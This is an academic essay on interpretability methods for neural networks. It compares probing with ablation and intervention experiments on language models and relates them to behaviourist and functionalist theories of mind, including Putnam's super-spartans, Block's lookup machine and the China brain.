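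### Where a feature is readable and where it matters

The layer where a probe works best may not be the one that matters most to the output. This was true of Huang and Chang's object-counting network, and Jiang found the same when comparing the layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model retrained on the bracket task. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8 percent, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where the model lost 30 points. Intervening only at layer 11 would have underestimated the effect.

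*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison within one layer. The researchers gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct language model factual statements and told it to give the wrong answer, True or False, for each. At layer 20, a probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into 16,384 components. They ranked the components twice, by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction and by how much a small change in it would affect the model's answer. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 components and 22 of their top 200.

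Deleting the 16 components most aligned with the probe changed about 7 percent of the answers. Deleting 16 components that ranked high on both lists changed 12 percent, and deleting 16 random ones changed less than 1 percent. The model still answered True or False every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it.

Deleting the truth probe's whole direction changed 18 percent of answers, more than any of these sets of components did, although the paper's title could give the impression that the model doesn't use what the probe found. The components' alignment with the probe was a poor guide to their effect on answers. When the researchers also considered how active each component was, they found 16 components that changed nearly as many answers as the whole direction.

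It is less clear that these components represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, deleting the 16 components that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model had originally answered True 710 times, so there were more True answers to change, but the deletion also changed a larger share of them, 12 percent compared with 4 percent of the False answers. Components that only push the model towards the word "True" could produce the same pattern.

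In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways in which a feature's decodability can fail to match its causal effect. They studied models trained on both text and images. For each model, they found the direction between its average representations of text and of images, then deleted that direction while the model worked on text-only tasks.

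In Chameleon-7B, a probe could perfectly distinguish navigation problems from logic problems at all 32 layers. But deleting the direction that separates them hurt performance on navigation problems most at layer 5 and not at all at layer 20.

BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, each with its own text-image direction. In a late layer, a probe that used only a state's position along the understanding direction could distinguish navigation problems from logic problems with 73 percent accuracy. But deleting this direction did not hurt performance on navigation more than on logic.

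Qwen3-VL-8B gave the reverse result. The direction with a strong causal effect distinguished the problem types with only 54 percent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 percent.

These contrasts are less surprising than they seem, because the two kinds of problem use different words and are easy to tell apart without spatial reasoning. There is no particular reason to expect a direction that helps a model track locations to also encode the kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained probes to tell whether a route ended ahead of its starting point or behind it. Across ten models, probes trained on the full hidden state were 83 to 90 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for always guessing the more common answer. The directions with causal effects were mostly poor predictors of this feature too.

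### Damage to other information

A deletion can hurt performance by removing something other than the intended feature. Suppose the probe in the pronoun example learns only from one-person biographies, where position and prior mention always agree. Then h₂ is always 0, and the probe can only use h₁, which combines both features. Deleting h₁ makes the position network write the name everywhere, so that network would wrongly appear to use prior mention. To avoid this, researchers need texts in which the two features vary independently.

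Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, note that a probe may rely on anything that helps it predict a concept. Removing what the probe uses can therefore leave part of the concept behind and destroy other information the task needs. In experiments with a chess program, they instead withheld concepts from training and measured how well the resulting program played. This method avoids the problem but, like feature ablation, doesn't test what an already trained network uses.

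Comparing a deletion with random deletions helps if the random ones remove as much of the hidden state. Deleting the same number of directions may not ensure this, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Zhang and colleagues scaled their random deletions in Chameleon-7B to match the size of the real one. Across the first eight layers, the real deletion hurt navigation 15.2 points more than logic, while the matched random deletions hurt navigation 1.9 points less than logic on average. But most random directions probably carry little that the model needs. Deleting the directions for another feature that a probe reads equally well would be a more demanding control.

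Testing the model on an unrelated task can also show whether the damage is specific. Deleting the direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on logic by 5.6. But the navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, and accuracy fell from 42 to 14 percent. A model that had only lost the location information and was guessing should have got roughly half of them right. The model may often have failed to give a valid answer, or it may have favoured the wrong answer. Counting invalid answers separately, as Tiwari and colleagues did, is therefore important.

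Restoring the feature is a further check. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels and retrained the output step, word accuracy recovered to 97 percent for the 12-label parts of speech, but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other useful information. Restoration also needs a random control. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, deleting a direction lowered Chameleon-7B's navigation score by 13.2 points, and adding it back at the next layer recovered 8.0. Adding random directions instead recovered 6.8 points on average, so we can infer little about that particular direction from the recovery.

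### States the model never meets

A network's later layers have learned to process the hidden states that ordinary inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that three common kinds of edit move hidden states outside this normal range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

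Suppose a version of the position network stores two copies of prior mention, b₁ and b₂, each either 0 or 1, and computes this score:

score = 2a − 1 + 3 × max(0, b₁ − b₂)

In any real text the two copies agree, so the last term is zero and prior mention has no effect. If a researcher takes a gap in an opening sentence that refers to a new person and changes only b₁ from 0 to 1, the score rises from −1 to 2 and the network writes a pronoun, as if it used prior mention. Changing both copies, as a real earlier mention would, leaves the score at −1.

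Antverg and Belinkov may have had a similar problem. They moved the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between its averages for the two genders, and the others by smaller multiples. The changes in gender show that the model can respond to these neurons, but the edited values may lie well outside the normal range.

Researchers can compare edited hidden states with ordinary ones to check whether the edits made them abnormal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this in experiments on how a model arrives at the confidence it reports. The edits changed the lengths of the hidden states by no more than ordinary variation would. The edited states' similarity to the originals was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, but that could still be unusually low, because 95 percent of pairs of ordinary states had a similarity of at least 0.997. Better evidence comes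 from the next token, where the same edits moved the hidden state about as far but had a markedly different effect on the reported confidence. That makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though the edits could still have activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Copying values from another ordinary run is usually safer than inventing them. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level state for one Sudoku with the state from another, the output shifted towards the second puzzle's given digits. This shows that the state contains puzzle-specific information that the model uses. But copying can create an unusual combination, since the rest of the network is still processing the first puzzle.

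### What a sound positive result would contain

Suppose researchers want to show that a language model uses prior mention at layer 6 when it chooses between "She" and "Anna Keller". A convincing result would include all of the following:

1. A probe reads prior mention at layer 6 well above its baseline, on texts where prior mention varies independently of position and other cues.
2. After the deletion, newly trained probes do no better than the baseline, including probes that can detect nonlinear patterns.
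3. The deletion changes the model's scores for the pronoun and the name much more than deletions of the same size do, both for random directions and for another readable feature.
4. The model still gives valid answers, and unrelated choices, such as the tense of the next verb, stay about the same.
5. Replacing the value for "already mentioned" with the value for "not yet mentioned", while keeping the hidden state within its normal range, turns "She" into "Anna Keller". The opposite replacement turns the name into the pronoun.

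The replacement test deserves the most weight because many kinds of damage can make a model less accurate, but few would make it switch to the other appropriate expression and leave the rest of its output intact. If a result meets every condition except the second, the researchers can still say that the model uses the copy of prior mention they edited, but not that it needs that copy, because another copy may be able to take over.

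## Behaviourism and functionalism about mental states

Behaviourism and functionalism differ on what makes something a pain, a belief or a desire. If mental states are only tendencies to behave, as some behaviourists held, then two people who would behave identically in every possible situation must have the same mental states. Functionalists think that the mental states of two such people could differ, because different combinations of inner states can lead to the same behaviour.

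### Two kinds of behaviourism

Behaviourism began as a proposal for reforming psychology. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) urged psychologists to stop studying consciousness and study behaviour, with the aim of predicting and controlling it. Their main method at the time was introspection, in which trained observers described their own experiences. Watson complained that this method couldn't settle disagreements. When a chemist fails to reproduce a result, other chemists suspect the apparatus or the chemicals, but when a psychologist failed to find the states of attention that a colleague had reported, the colleague could blame the psychologist's training. Psychologists could not even agree whether there were four colour sensations or an enormous number.

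Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychologists should study only stimuli and responses. It doesn't imply that there are no mental states. Watson wrote that one could assume or deny consciousness in any animal without affecting the study of its behaviour.

B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the next generation, accepted that private experiences exist but argued that inner states add nothing to an explanation of behaviour. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, he calls his toothache "just as physical as my typewriter, though not public". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he reasoned that the environment changes something inside an animal, and that this change produces behaviour. If each step follows from the previous one by a law, then a law must also connect the environment directly to the behaviour, so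 a psychologist can leave out the middle step. Suppose a hungry rat has often received food after pressing a lever while a light was on. Skinner would explain its next press by this history and the light, without mentioning any belief about the lever.

Critics thought that such experiments relied on mental states without acknowledging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of experimenters keeping their rats below normal weight, which ensures that the rats are hungry and want the food. Skinner could answer that a psychologist can measure the rat's weight or the time since its last meal. That answer works less well for how people interpret what they see. Having often enjoyed ice cream won't make someone reach for a cone that they don't recognise as ice cream.

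Logical behaviourism is a claim about what mental words mean. Carl Hempel held in the 1930s that every meaningful psychological statement has a translation that contains no psychological concepts. His translations could use any physical facts, including facts about the inside of the body, so he is less clearly a behaviourist than Gilbert Ryle. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) tied mental words to dispositions to behave. On this view, "Amelia is thirsty" means roughly that she would drink some water if someone offered it.

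Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, an essay first published in 1980, explains Ryle's idea of a disposition with the example of brittleness. For Ryle, to call a glass brittle is just to say that it breaks easily, not that it has a hidden condition that causes it to break. Similarly, on Ryle's view, to say that someone is in pain is only to say what they would do in various circumstances, and pain doesn't cause groaning.

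Logical behaviourism is attractive because if the word "pain" referred to something purely private, it would be hard to explain how parents teach it to children or how anyone applies it to other people. A person can accept either kind of behaviourism without the other. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul could still follow Watson's rule in the laboratory, and a logical behaviourist has no reason to ban mental words from psychology, since on this view those words already describe behaviour.

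### Behaviour depends on other mental states

In 1957, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised what became perhaps the most influential objection to logical behaviourism. It has four steps.

1. If logical behaviourism is true, any statement about a belief or desire means the same as a statement about behaviour that contains no mental words.
2. What a belief or desire leads someone to do depends on their other beliefs and desires.
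3. An accurate statement of the behaviour must therefore mention those other beliefs and desires.
4. The same applies to each of them, so the translation never gets rid of mental words.

In Block's example, a behaviourist might say that someone who wants an ice cream will take a cone if offered one. But the person won't take it if they think it is a tube of axle grease, or if they care more about losing weight or not owing anyone a favour. The behaviourist can add "other things being equal", but the other things are themselves beliefs and desires.

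The behaviourist's best reply is to translate mental words as a group rather than one at a time. A belief that it will rain doesn't correspond to any particular behaviour on its own, but combined with a desire to stay dry, it corresponds to taking an umbrella. If every complete set of mental states had its own pattern of behaviour, the circularity would disappear.

The difficulty is that different sets of beliefs and desires can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who expects rain and enjoys walking in it will leave the umbrella at home, and so will someone who expects sunshine. But we could tell these people apart by asking them about the weather or offering them a bet on it. So to refute the revised behaviourism, a critic would have to describe people whose mental states differ even though their behaviour would match in every situation.

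### Pain without pain behaviour

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, describes people who feel pain but don't show it. He begins by comparing pains to diseases. After researchers discovered the virus that causes polio, doctors decided that some patients with all the symptoms of polio had never had the disease. Putnam argues that this did not change the meaning of "polio", which had always referred to whatever disease was normally responsible for those symptoms. He thinks that pain, similarly, is what normally causes people to wince and groan, so it can occur without that behaviour.

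Putnam then imagines a community of "super-spartans", who believe it is wrong to show pain. The adults have trained themselves never to wince, scream or clench their fists. They may mention that they are in agony, but only in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist could point out that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years even newborn babies speak the language and share the ideology. The behaviourist could still point to what they say about their pains. Putnam therefore adds "super-super-spartans", who never admit to being in pain and pretend not to know the word, though they may privately think the pain is unbearable.

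1. If pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways, nobody can be in pain without that disposition.
2. There could be super-super-spartans, who are in pain but have no disposition to show it.
3. Pain is therefore not a disposition to behave.

Perfect actors who pretend to be in pain make the opposite point, since they have all the right dispositions without the pain.

Putnam's reply mostly addresses the charge that his story is untestable. A behaviourist might say that if nobody could distinguish super-super-spartans from people who had never felt pain, there is no real difference between them. Putnam answers that only their outward behaviour is the same, and that scientists could also examine their brains. He imagines that a simple code turns brain waves into English sentences, and that in ordinary people these sentences match their thoughts. If the same code turned a super-super-spartan's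 brain waves into complaints about pain, scientists would have good evidence of pain. They reason similarly when they infer from sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to check.

The behaviourist can give a better reply using Ryle's example. A glass packed in foam is still brittle, even though it won't break when dropped. Perhaps the super-super-spartans likewise still have a disposition to scream, but their self-control prevents it from showing. Putnam's own description gives this some support, because he says that they have to stop themselves from screaming.

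But we can describe foam without mentioning brittleness, whereas the self-control consists of mental states, such as a desire not to disgrace one's family. The behaviourist also has to translate these into behaviour. Translating them together with pain doesn't help, because people who are in pain and determined to hide it behave exactly like people who are not in pain. So if Putnam's story is coherent, and nobody has found a contradiction in it, the objection succeeds against any definition of pain in terms of behaviour alone.

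### Sensible answers from a list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block accepts that these arguments refute behaviourism about pain, belief and desire. But he points out that they don't refute a behaviourist account of intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. Intelligent people can pretend to be stupid, but they still have the capacity to answer sensibly. It is also hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend perfectly to have it. A behaviourist could therefore define intelligence, at least in conversation, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

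Block's counterexample is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Someone could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. Block imagines programmers listing every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the strings that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth.

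The machine's replies always make sense, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It makes a clever pun only if one of the programmers thought of it.

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, the machine is intelligent.
2. The machine is not intelligent, because it only looks up replies that other people have chosen.
3. Intelligence is therefore more than that capacity, and depends partly on what goes on inside.

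Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Spectators may think he is a genius until they learn his method.

One reply is that the machine is impossible. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist is defining intelligence. This is a good answer to a definition, but it has much less force against the weaker claim that sensible conversation is reliable evidence of intelligence in practice, although Block suggests that a smaller machine with a limited vocabulary and some conversational tricks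 might be feasible.

A behaviourist could also change the definition to exclude any method whose demands grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. But Block notes that this would be a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what he was arguing for.

The most direct defence is to find something wrong with the machine's behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, not because of its inner processes. One might object, for example, that it can't discuss this morning's news, or that it will run out of strings after an hour. Block replies that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent, and that people can't keep talking forever either.

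The behaviourist can insist that a person could keep responding if nothing interfered, while the machine would run out of responses. Block accepts this difference, but argues that the behaviourist would have to mention memory, motivation and other mental mechanisms to explain what "if nothing interfered" means. This seems right, and it brings back the problem that Chisholm and Geach raised.

Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies is not intelligent. He doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently.

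### What functionalists claim

According to functionalism, a state is a pain because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of. This role is its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Block writes that functionalists, unlike behaviourists, regard mental states as real causes of behaviour and define each one partly by its connections to the others.

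Block uses a drinks machine to show how a system's states can be defined in terms of each other. Suppose a Coke costs ten cents and the machine accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). The machine has two states, S1 and S2.

| Current state | Someone inserts a nickel | Someone inserts a dime |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | No output, go to S2 | Coke, stay in S1 |
| S2 | Coke, go to S1 | Coke and a nickel, go to S1 |

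A nickel produces a Coke in S2 but nothing in S1. A full description of S1 has to mention that a nickel moves the machine to S2, and a full description of S2 has to mention S1. Functionalists don't think that the machine wants money, but some early ones, including Putnam, thought that a vastly more complicated table could define human mental states in the same way.

Functionalism in this sense differs from the school of functional psychology that Watson criticised in 1913. That school studied the biological significance of conscious processes, while its rivals tried to break consciousness down into its elements. Watson complained that the functional psychologists still used their rivals' vocabulary of sensations and perceptions, and he called behaviourism "the only consistent and logical functionalism". He meant a psychology of how organisms adjust to their environment, not a theory that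 defines mental states by their causal roles. Skinner used "functional analysis" to mean a study of how behaviour varies with the environment.

### A definition of pain

Functionalism may seem as circular as behaviourism if its definition of pain mentions worry and its definition of worry mentions pain. The standard solution, from Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), is to define a whole group of mental words at once, building on a technique of the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Block demonstrates the method with a deliberately crude theory of pain.

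1. State the theory: "Pin pricks cause pain. Pain causes worry and loud noises. Worry causes a wrinkled brow."
2. Replace each mental word with a letter: "Pin pricks cause x. x causes y and loud noises. y causes a wrinkled brow."
3. State that there are such states: "There are states x and y such that pin pricks cause x, x causes y and loud noises, and y causes a wrinkled brow." Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence.
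4. Use that sentence to define pain. In the symbols of logic, where ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and":

p is in pain if and only if ∃x ∃y (pin pricks cause x ∧ x causes y and loud noises ∧ y causes a wrinkled brow ∧ p is in x)

The definition gives pain a cause (pin pricks), an effect on behaviour (loud noises) and a link to another mental state (worry). It contains no mental words, so it isn't circular. Worry appears only as y, the state that x causes and that wrinkles the brow. To define worry, we keep the same sentence but end it with "p is in y".

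This resembles the behaviourist's plan to translate many mental words at once, but the Ramsey sentence says that there are inner states with these causes and effects. The functionalist can therefore describe what distinguishes a super-super-spartan in pain from one who feels nothing. We can add a third state z, the determination to hide pain, which a strict upbringing causes and which stops x from causing loud noises. The two super-super-spartans behave in the same way, but the one in pain is in both x and z, while the other is only in z.

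A functionalist can also agree with Block about the lookup machine. The machine's internal states only record its place in a list, so they don't have the causal roles of beliefs and desires.

A serious definition would need a much better theory, and functionalists disagree about where that theory should come from. Some, like Lewis, use what everyone knows about the mind, such as that people in pain usually want it to stop. Others rely on scientific psychology. According to the entry on functionalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition based on common knowledge may be so general that it includes things without minds, while one based on a detailed scientific theory may exclude creatures whose minds work a little differently from ours.

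### Multiple realisability

The definition doesn't specify what x is made of. Suppose that in humans, activity in nerve fibres called C-fibres has the causal role of pain. In a Martian with a completely different body, some other physical state might have this role. According to functionalism, both can be in pain. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different kinds of physical state can have the same causal role. Block gives the analogy of a carburettor, which is whatever mixes petrol and air and sends the mixture on to be burned. A Mercedes and a Ford may use different devices to do this, but both devices are carburettors.

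In the 1960s, Putnam and Jerry Fodor used multiple realisability to argue against the identity theory, which says that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. If pain were activity in C-fibres, no creature without C-fibres could be in pain, even if its behaviour and internal organisation were the same as ours.

Lewis thought that functionalism and the identity theory were compatible. In his view, "pain" refers to whatever state has the causal role of pain, which can be one brain state in people and another in dogs. Block explains this with the phrase "the winning number", which may refer to 37 in one draw and another number in the next. Block objects that this doesn't tell us what the pains of people and dogs have in common, which has to be their causal role. According to Block, Lewis agreed that *having* pain means having a state with that role, so much of their disagreement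 is about what the noun "pain" refers to.

It is less clear how common multiple realisation is among real creatures. Neuroscientists group brain states into broader categories than early identity theorists assumed, so animals with somewhat different brains may share the same type of brain state. Human mental states may also get their causal roles partly from hormones and other features of the body, in which case fewer kinds of physical system could have states with the same roles. These points weaken the argument from actual animals, but they don't show that a creature would need human biology to feel pain.

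### Could something have the right organisation and feel nothing?

Functionalism may attribute mental states too generously. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, argues that it shares this fault with behaviourism. He imagines that the people of China agree to reproduce the functional organisation of his mind for a while. They receive signals from an artificial body and pass messages to one another by satellite, so that together they do what the parts of his brain would do. (A brain has many more neurons than China has people, but the argument doesn't depend on the number.)

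If functionalism is true, anything with the same functional organisation as a person in pain is also in pain. So when the artificial body is injured, the nation as a whole should feel pain, in addition to anything its citizens feel. Block finds this absurd and concludes that a state can have the causal role of pain without feeling like anything.

Functionalists reply that we shouldn't trust this reaction, because we are not used to thinking of slow, enormous systems spread over a continent as having minds. It is also hard to picture the system's whole organisation at once. A brain might seem just as unlikely to have a mind to an observer small enough to walk around inside it, who would see cells exchanging signals but nothing that looked like pain.

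Sydney Shoemaker offered a different defence. A state with exactly the same causal role as pain would also make a person believe they were in pain. Shoemaker argued that if such a state could occur without any feeling, people's beliefs about their own pain would not give them knowledge that they felt anything. Block rejects this argument, and philosophers still disagree about it.

Functionalists can dismiss the intuition about China and still consistently accept Block's verdict on the lookup machine. The machine's answers are sensible because the programmers chose each one in advance. Nobody has worked out the nation's responses beforehand, and the citizens produce them by carrying out the same steps as a brain. But this difference doesn't explain why a state with a certain causal role should hurt, so the China objection remains serious for functionalism about pain. It is less of a threat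 to functionalism about beliefs, since many philosophers think a belief doesn't have to feel like anything.

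## How far the two methods match the two accounts

Feature ablation and behaviourism both ignore what happens inside a system, while probing and functionalism both take an interest in it. The resemblance suggests an argument:

1. Feature ablation uses only a network's inputs and its performance, as a behaviourist would.
2. Probing looks for a state inside the network, as a functionalist would.
3. Behaviourism and functionalism disagree about what it is to know something.
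4. So researchers who choose between the methods are choosing between two accounts of knowing.

The two accounts disagree, but each method captures only part of what its supposed counterpart requires. Even a perfect match wouldn't support the conclusion, because researchers can use a method without believing the theory of mind that resembles it.

### Comparisons with schools of psychology

Several authors have compared research on neural networks with schools of psychology, though none of the comparisons below pairs feature ablation with behaviourism and probing with functionalism. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, come closest. In their analogy, behaviourist psychology corresponds to feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a particular output. The cognitive revolution of the 1960s corresponds to the study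 of networks' internal representations, which includes probing. Behaviourists had struggled to explain how people learn languages, solve problems and hold things in working memory, so psychologists turned to mental representations.

Both halves of this comparison differ from the argument above. Feature attribution explains the output of one trained network, whereas feature ablation compares two networks. The cognitive revolution changed what psychologists studied, while functionalism is a claim about what makes a state a belief or a pain. A psychologist could have joined the revolution and still accepted the identity theory. Davies and Khakzar also call the two styles of research complementary. That makes sense for methods, but behaviourism and functionalism conflict over cases such as Block's lookup machine.

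Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, divides research on large language models into "behaviorist" work on their outputs and "internalist" work on their internal states. Trott compares the first to cognitive psychology and the second to neuroscience. The comparison to cognitive psychology is surprising because that field displaced behaviourism. Cognitive psychologists use behaviour, such as people's errors and reaction times, to test theories about inner processes. Trott's "behaviorist" therefore describes a kind of evidence, which a researcher can collect while holding any view of the mind.

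*Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) draws on the distinction in linguistics between competence (knowing a language) and performance (using it on a given occasion). It proposes measuring a model's performance with behavioural tasks and its competence by analysing its internal representations. But the paper counts a model as competent only if its representations enable the correct behaviour, and a probe score can't show that they do.

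Barez and colleagues treat behavioural methods, input attribution, probing and the mechanistic study of networks' computations as separate families, so current research doesn't divide neatly into two groups.

### Two networks compared with one network in two situations

Behaviourists ask how one creature would behave in different situations. Feature ablation compares two networks trained differently, which is more like comparing two animals with different upbringings. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) likens experiments that change a language model's training data to controlled rearing, in which researchers raise animals under different conditions.

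Researchers could raise one group of rats with a light that shows when pressing a lever will produce food, and another group without the light. If both groups get the same amount of food, the light doesn't help rats master this task. But the result doesn't show how the rats without the light decide when to press. They might hear the dispenser filling. To find out, researchers would have to experiment on those rats, for instance by silencing the dispenser.

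Investigators did something similar with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) recounts that they questioned Hans with and without blinkers, and varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans did well only when the questioner knew it, so they concluded, without looking inside him, that he was relying on unintentional cues.

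Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a pronoun network. If the second sentence introduces Tom Reyes, as in the earlier example, the position network writes a pronoun and the mention network writes his name. This experiment distinguishes two networks that feature ablation on one-person biographies could not tell apart, and a strict behaviourist could accept every step.

A gain also leaves out most of a network's behaviour. If two networks each choose correctly at 850 of 1,000 gaps, the gain is zero. But if they make their errors at different gaps, they disagree at 300 of the 1,000. A behaviourist would count that as a large difference in behaviour, even though the scores are equal.

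Feature ablation is closer to Skinner's behaviourism than to Ryle's, because Skinner explained an animal's behaviour by its history and feature ablation varies a network's history. But Skinner would have explained a rat's lever-pressing by what had happened to that rat, whereas feature ablation measures a gain by comparing two networks with different histories.

### A probe finds only part of a causal role

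A state's causal role includes its causes and its effects. A probe gives only correlational evidence about the causes and none about the effects. Elazar and colleagues found that the accuracy of ordinary probes did not correlate with how much the probed features mattered to BERT's predictions.

Philosophers make a similar point about representation. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), mainstream theories set three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a feature: it must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. Standard probing provides evidence only that the pattern carries information. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns each condition into a test, and its test of influence uses a probe to decide what to remove from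 the hidden state.

An example illustrates the condition about misrepresentation. A text has mentioned Anna Kellner, and the next gap refers to a different woman, Anna Keller. The network confuses the names, and its hidden state takes the value it usually has for people already mentioned. This state misrepresents the text and leads the network to write "She". A functionalist can accept this as a mistaken belief, because a causal role concerns what typically causes a state, so it allows exceptions.

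Davies and Khakzar describe an account of knowing that would fit a plain probe. They say some probing research makes the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict that property from its hidden states. This definition doesn't mention effects, so it isn't functionalist. It would imply that the position network represents prior mention, even though that information never affects its output.

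It also differs from the accounts in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), which distinguishes three ways a system might know a rule. In the weakest sense, the system's outputs merely conform to the rule, which is close to behaviourism. In the strongest sense, the system stores the rule explicitly, as a database might store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and retrieves it to produce an answer. Tacit knowledge falls between them: the system has no stored rule, but its internal causal structure explains why its behaviour follows one. Even explicit knowledge has a causal role here, because the stored item must help produce the answer.

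Researchers have sometimes drawn conclusions about causes from probe scores alone. In a 2019 experiment that Trott describes, Ian Tenney and colleagues found that probes could read parts of speech from BERT's early layers but relied more on later layers to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Davies and Khakzar explain that such results led to the "pipeline hypothesis" that BERT processes language in the same order as older hand-built systems, with grammar before meaning. But the scores show only where a probe can read each kind of information, not which results feed into which others.

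An intervention tests a state's effects, which brings probing closer to functionalism. But one successful edit tests only a small part of a causal role, because functionalists also define a state by its relations to other inner states. For example, knowing that the text has mentioned Keller should lead to "She" in most texts, but to her name if the text has just mentioned another woman. It should also affect other choices, such as whether to write "a baker" or "the baker".

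The closest match to functionalism among the methods that Davies and Khakzar discuss is causal abstraction. Researchers first write down a small causal model of how they think the network works. For the pronoun task it might say:

- An earlier mention causes x.
- A recent mention of another woman causes y.
- The network writes "She" if x is present and y is absent.

Researchers then look for parts of the network that correspond to x and y, copy the values of those parts from one run into another, and check whether the output changes as the small model predicts. The small model resembles a Ramsey sentence, since both posit inner states with certain causes and effects. Davies and Khakzar reported in 2024 that researchers had tried this method only on simplified models and tasks or in one layer at a time.

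### Using a method without the theory

Watson restricted psychology to behavioural evidence without denying that there are inner states. *Position* (2026) similarly argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, but describes the study of networks' internals as complementary, because some researchers can use a behavioural test to find a pattern and others can then investigate how the network produces it.

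The same attitude is common in research on pronouns and names. Van Deemter (2023), in *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models*, distinguishes product models, which describe only how outputs depend on inputs, from process models, which are meant to imitate what happens in people's minds. Someone can build a product model of pronoun choice without denying that writers think about whom they have mentioned.

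A logical behaviourist could equally well use a probe. An engineer who accepts Ryle's account of brittleness may still examine a glass under a microscope to predict whether it will break. Similarly, a behaviourist could examine hidden states to predict what the network would write in texts nobody has tried. Functionalists also need behavioural evidence, because behaviour is part of every causal role they describe.

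Chen and colleagues added their measure of feature importance because a low probe score might mean only that a feature doesn't matter for choosing between pronouns and names. Using one method to help interpret the other didn't require them to switch between theories of knowledge.

The neuroscientist David Marr, whose work Davies and Khakzar, Trott and *Position* all cite, offers a better comparison for the two methods. He distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system: what it computes, which representations and steps it uses, and how it physically carries them out. Descriptions at different levels can all be true together, unlike rival accounts of knowing. For example, the mention network fills a gap in a text with a pronoun or a name. It does this by recording whether the text has mentioned the person and checking that record, which it stores in particular numbers.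 A gain is mainly evidence about what the network has to compute, since it shows whether extra information makes the task easier. A probe is evidence about the representations, but it can't establish the steps that use them.

### Shallow and deep functional descriptions

Marr's levels also suggest that behaviourism and functionalism are less sharply opposed than the argument assumes. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) extend his three levels to five in order to compare theories of consciousness. The shallowest level covers only inputs and outputs. The next adds the information processing that connects them, and the deeper ones add the system's physical causal structure, its body and its environment. Chandaria and colleagues call analytic (or logical) behaviourism a "shallow functionalism", because it defines mental states by what a system does but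 counts only its outward behaviour.

In their scheme, each theory picks out a critical level, which is the coarsest description that still includes everything relevant to consciousness. We can ask the same question about knowledge. The mention network's score for the pronoun is 2b − 1, where b is 1 after a prior mention and 0 otherwise. Another network might store two numbers instead. The first, r, is 1 if the last mention was in the previous sentence, and the second, d, is 1 if it was further back. Its score is:

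score = 2(r + d) − 1

Since r + d always equals b, the two networks give the same score for every text, so a behaviourist has to say that they know the same things. A functionalist can also treat them as the same, by describing both as having some internal record of prior mention that determines the choice. But a more detailed description distinguishes them, because setting d to zero makes only the second network miss distant mentions while still detecting recent ones. Functionalism by itself doesn't settle how detailed the description should be. By the everyday meaning of "knows that the text has mentioned her", both networks should probably count.

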